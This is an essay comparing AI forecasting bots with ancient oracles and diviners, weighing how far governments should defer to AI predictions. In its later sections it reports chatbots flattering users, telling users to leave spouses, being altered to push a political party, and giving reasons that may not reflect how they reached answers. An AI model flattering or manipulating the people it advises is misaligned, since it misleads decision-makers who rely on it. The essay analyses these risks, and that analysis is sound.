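The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz makes the broadest case in her book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026. She writes that predictions are often "power moves disguised as quests for knowledge" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *Prophecy*). She explains her reasoning in *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026). A prediction sounds like a description, but facts belong to the past, so it can be at best an educated guess. It can also work as a command, as when someone says it will rain tomorrow to mean that you should take an umbrella. When a financial agency says that a country is heading for trouble, investors leave, and their leaving causes the trouble.

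Véliz also theorizes that bureaucrats who had neither divine right nor votes needed some other way to justify their decisions, and that statistics gave them one. She thinks algorithms now serve the same purpose, because an official can say that the algorithm decided.

The anthropologist Webb Keane and the legal scholar Scott Shapiro (2023) are more concerned with how chatbots appear to their users. *Deus ex machina* begins with apps that answer moral questions in the voice of Jesus or Krishna. They argue that any chatbot can seem divine, because it has no body, draws on more information than a person could know, and reaches its answers in ways nobody can explain. They compare chatbots to divination on the Indonesian island of Sumba, where people read entrails when they face moral or political troubles and do not try to explain how the method works.

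In the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?*, Keane says that he can discount advice from a person whose history he knows, but he cannot see the human sources behind an algorithm's answer. This is close to Boyer's explanation of why people trust diviners. Keane's example is the Moral Machine, which collected more than a million people's choices about whom a self-driving car should hit. The participants were overwhelmingly men under 35 who liked computer games, though the combined result sounds like the opinion of humanity.

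Lazaro's *Algorithmic Divination* (2023) finds the modern argument about algorithms already present in Cicero's dialogue on divination. Quintus argues that people should judge divination by its results, even if nobody can explain them, just as they treat frogs as a sign of rain. Big data enthusiasts say much the same about correlations. Cicero replies by asking how a cleft in a liver could be connected to the discovery of treasure. For a modern parallel, Lazaro points to lenders who can judge borrowers by the typing errors in their text messages or the battery level of their phones.

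Quintus's principle was sound, since doctors used effective remedies long before they could explain them. But his evidence was weak, because he told stories about predictions that came true and kept no count of the failures. Lazaro also thinks the comparison has limits, because developers can check their data and correct for known errors. He thinks this justifies stronger claims for algorithms than diviners could make.

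Tyler McBrien, who interviewed Véliz, suggested that forecasters who know the future is uncertain are only trying to narrow the possibilities, and asked why people could not both predict and prepare. She agreed that they should do both. She looks at a weather app every day, and she praises scientists who use AI to predict how molecules will interact, because they then test the promising ones in a laboratory. She objects mainly to predictions of what people will do, which can change their behaviour.

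That concession covers weather forecasts but not much of what a ruler wants to know, which is usually about rivals, allies and voters. But Véliz goes too far when she says that predictions cannot be verified or falsified. One event cannot refute a forecast of 70 per cent, but a hundred such forecasts can be tested together. If only 40 of the events happen, the forecaster is less accurate than claimed.

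### Who believes an invented prediction

In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), Lee, Amores and colleagues tested whether people treat AI predictions like horoscopes. They gave 238 people sham astrology and personality assessments and had them play a simulated investment game. Each person then received invented predictions about their investing, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. Half the participants received favourable predictions and half received unfavourable ones.

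People who believed the astrological prediction were also more likely to believe the AI one. With other traits held constant, participants who rated the astrology one point higher on a seven-point scale rated the AI about 0.31 points higher. On average, participants rated the astrology 0.66 points less valid than the AI, and personality psychology about as valid as the AI. The study did not detect more scepticism of the AI among analytic thinkers, so ministers who think analytically may be just as likely to believe its advice.

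This is reasonable evidence that the label "AI" can make a worthless prediction convincing. But some people give generous ratings to anything, and since the same people rated all three predictions, that habit could produce part of the correlation. The participants were not rulers, and they risked nothing by giving a high rating. The experiment also did not test whether AI can predict anything, so it does not show that people are superstitious when they trust a system with a good record.

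Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, studied people in China who use chatbots for fortune-telling. They interviewed 22 regular users and collected 1,842 posts from online communities over three weeks. Users often repeated a question with small changes until they got an answer they liked, then shared it with others who helped confirm it. People who wanted comfort or entertainment accepted the answers most readily. Those facing major decisions were more careful and treated the chatbot as one source among several.

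Mesopotamian courts also resubmitted plans that had received bad omens, but each attempt required a sheep and some of a diviner's time. A minister can ask a chatbot the same question twenty times in a morning and show the cabinet the most favourable answer, so the precedent makes this kind of cheating look harder than it now is. The users Ling and colleagues interviewed were fortune-telling enthusiasts, so their habits may not be typical, though a minister who has already chosen a policy has a similar motive.

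### Forecasts that anyone can score

The biggest difference between diviners and AI forecasters is that people can measure how accurate the AI forecasters are, and some are very accurate. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. Nobody knows the answers when the questions open, so the AI systems cannot have learned them in training.

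Metaculus scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose a bot gives a ceasefire an 80 per cent chance and a human team gives it 60. If the ceasefire happens, the bot beats the humans by 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about 29 points. If it does not, the bot loses by 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about 69. Over many such questions, the bot outscores the humans only if the event happens more than about 71 per cent of the time. Under this rule, a diviner's flat yes would count as a 100 per cent forecast, and he would lose by an infinite margin the first time he was wrong.

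In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) expected AI to overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027, but results from a tournament then under way suggested that the gap was closing faster than that. On 99 questions from the first months of the year, covering subjects from elections to car deliveries, a team of the best bots lost to a team of ten professionals by 1.25 points on average, too little to distinguish from a tie. In the spring of 2025 the bots had lost by 20. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point loss is like giving 49 per cent to something that happened when the humans gave it 60, while a 1.25-point loss is like giving it a little over 59.

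Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. But on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, says he spent less than 150 hours on it. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI company, compares such results to exhibition matches.

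Other success stories are weaker evidence than tournament results, which include the losers. A developer at the start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. That takes nearly 16 doublings. Someone betting everything on a fair coin each time would win 16 times in a row about once in 65,000 attempts, and Kalshi has many customers. He may well have been skilful, but newspapers choose such winners after the event, as chroniclers chose prophecies that came true.

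For short-term questions with clear answers, the history of divination makes deference to AI look more dangerous than it is. A government that rejected the best forecasting bots because Delphi was unreliable would lose good information.

### The questions rulers ask

Croesus asked the oracle whether he should start a war, not whether there would be one that year. Such a question is *conditional*, because it concerns what would happen if somebody took a particular step. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. Experts there think AI has improved but is still behind the best humans, and they are preparing a better test.

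Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government. In a hypothetical set of 100 border crises, 40 are severe and 60 mild. War follows half the severe ones and a tenth of the mild ones, whether or not anyone mobilises troops. Governments mobilise in 30 of the severe crises and ten of the mild ones. War then follows 16 of the 40 mobilisations, or 40 per cent, but only 10 of the other 60 cases, or 17 per cent. A forecaster could correctly report both figures, and a minister would conclude that mobilising more than doubles the risk of war, when the rates differ only because governments mobilise mostly in severe crises.

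The precedent roughly fits such advice. The government takes only one course, so nobody can fully check the advice, just as nobody could fully check an astrologer's choice of hour for a treaty. A bot's success in forecasting oil prices cannot settle whether a government should go to war, any more than Verbiest's correct predictions of shadow lengths could settle the dispute over the unlucky funeral.

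The problem gets worse over longer periods. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, though good AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

### Tendencies nobody intended

A sheep's liver has no aims, so any corrupt answer was the work of a person. Investigators could look for a motive and a payment, as in the scandal over the bribed priestess at Delphi. Keane and Shapiro fear that a criminal or a political party could likewise alter a chatbot to give the answers they want. They report that some Krishna apps have advised users to support India's ruling party.

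But a language model can also develop a bias that nobody intended. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, then adjust it by rewarding some answers over others, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. Keane and Shapiro mention a chatbot that told users to leave their spouses, which its makers almost certainly did not want.

Suppose a model that advises defence ministries overstates by five percentage points the chance that a show of force will succeed. If the true chance is near one in two, the margin of error after *n* cases is about 1/√*n*, so auditors would need some 400 comparable cases to tell the bias from bad luck. No government has that many. Several of the bribes in the ancient stories came to light because someone talked, but an unintended bias has no accomplice who could reveal it. In this respect the precedent makes deference to AI look less dangerous than it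 is.

Developers can look for such tendencies in a way that diviners could not, by testing a model on thousands of invented crises before any government uses it. How much this helps depends on how closely the invented crises resemble the real one.

### Answers that suit the listener

The king's wishes could not change the marks on a liver, although the diviner could describe them tactfully. A chatbot can adapt its answers to the user, as Ndembu diviners did, and produce a fluent argument for any conclusion it reaches. The articles praising AI forecasters describe such arguments as a strength because a written rationale helps persuade decision-makers.

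The danger is that users reward agreement. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, people who received bad news rated the prediction 1.19 points less valid than those who received good news, although all the predictions were made up. A chatbot trained on ratings from people like these will learn to give good news. Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to the model behind ChatGPT after a few days because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

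Esarhaddon could at least assume that his scholars feared him, and discount their comforting answers. A president who consults a chatbot may think that no one is trying to please him, and so trust it as he would a liver read for omens. But the chatbot has learned to please its users, which makes the courtier a closer precedent here. Comparing it to a liver makes it look safer than it is.

A forecasting bot is less prone to this fault if its developers train and select it for accuracy instead of popularity. Metaculus instructs its own bots to describe how an event might fail to happen, and how it might happen, before they state a probability. Keane and Shapiro asked for this in 2023, when they complained that chatbots did not show their sources and sounded more certain than they should. But a minister who receives such a forecast can still ask an ordinary chatbot to write a speech arguing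 against it.

### One model, many governments

Delphi answered rival cities, and one AI model can answer far more clients than the Pythia did on her few working days. Human experts can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast and takes ten minutes.

Governments that use the same model share its mistakes. Using several models helps, but less than it appears to. Suppose a government asks five models, each of which is wrong about a fifth of the time, and follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If half of each model's mistakes come from misleading news reports used by all five, the figure rises to about 11 per cent, and adding more models cannot bring it below 10 per cent. Diviners whom a king kept apart could likewise make the same mistakes,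 because they used the same books.

The tournament results support combining a few good systems. The best bot alone lost to the professionals by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots lost by about 2 points. Larger teams did worse because the additional bots were weaker.

If rival governments use the same model, each could ask it what advice the other has probably received, much as Ludovico Sforza's rivals could have worked out his lucky hours. Warnings could also bring about what they predict. If two neighbours both learn that the model estimates a 40 per cent chance of war between them, each has reason to arm before the other does. But wars sometimes start because both sides expect to win, and a forecast that both trusted might prevent some of those.

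The company that runs the model can also see the questions, unless the government has its own copy. Joan Quigley knew one president's travel plans, but a popular AI company could learn what dozens of governments are worried about. Delphi presumably learned a good deal this way too, though only from clients who sent envoys. The danger is the same with AI, but on a much larger scale. One of Preseen's founders worries instead that Russia or China may have better systems than he does.

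### Records and punishments

Literary Hub's *The Power of Prophecy from Apollo to AI*, an excerpt from Véliz's book, describes Alexander of Abonoteichus, who ran a fraudulent oracle on the Black Sea in the second century AD. He kept records of his important answers, and when one turned out wrong, he destroyed it and wrote a better one.

AI forecasters can leave records that are much harder to rewrite. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), published by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, gives forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with the reasoning behind them. Readers can also see which questions have since been settled. Developers can also clear a bot's memory, give it the information available on some past date and ask again with different wording, which nobody could do with the Pythia. An auditor could use this to check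 whether the wording of a chancellor's question had produced the answer he got.

These records make deference to AI less dangerous than the precedents suggest, but only if someone independent can read them. A ruler who consults a chatbot in secret can delete the conversation. The records also include only what the model wrote, and the reasons it gave may not be what produced its answer.

Rulers could punish diviners. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics The Perils of AI Predictions*, a review of Véliz's book, repeats the story that Tiberius had court astrologers thrown off cliffs when their predictions failed. Such threats probably encouraged flattery more than accuracy, and the arrest of an astrologer in Sri Lanka may have had the same effect. Nobody can frighten a model this way, which is an advantage, but a government can threaten to cancel its maker's contract.

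The disadvantage is that officials may also escape blame. When the Delphians removed a corrupt priestess, they at least identified a person who had done wrong. Véliz fears that people who use algorithms will say, "Well, it wasn't me. It was the algorithm." Here the precedent makes deference to AI look less dangerous than it is, unless the law holds officials responsible for the advice they act on.

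Véliz's example of people resisting comes from Britain during the Covid pandemic, when students could not sit their exams and the government used an algorithm to predict their grades. The students protested in the streets and the government gave way. Véliz thinks they succeeded because the algorithm affected so many people at once and everybody knew about it. She says most people treated unjustly by an algorithm never find out that one was involved.
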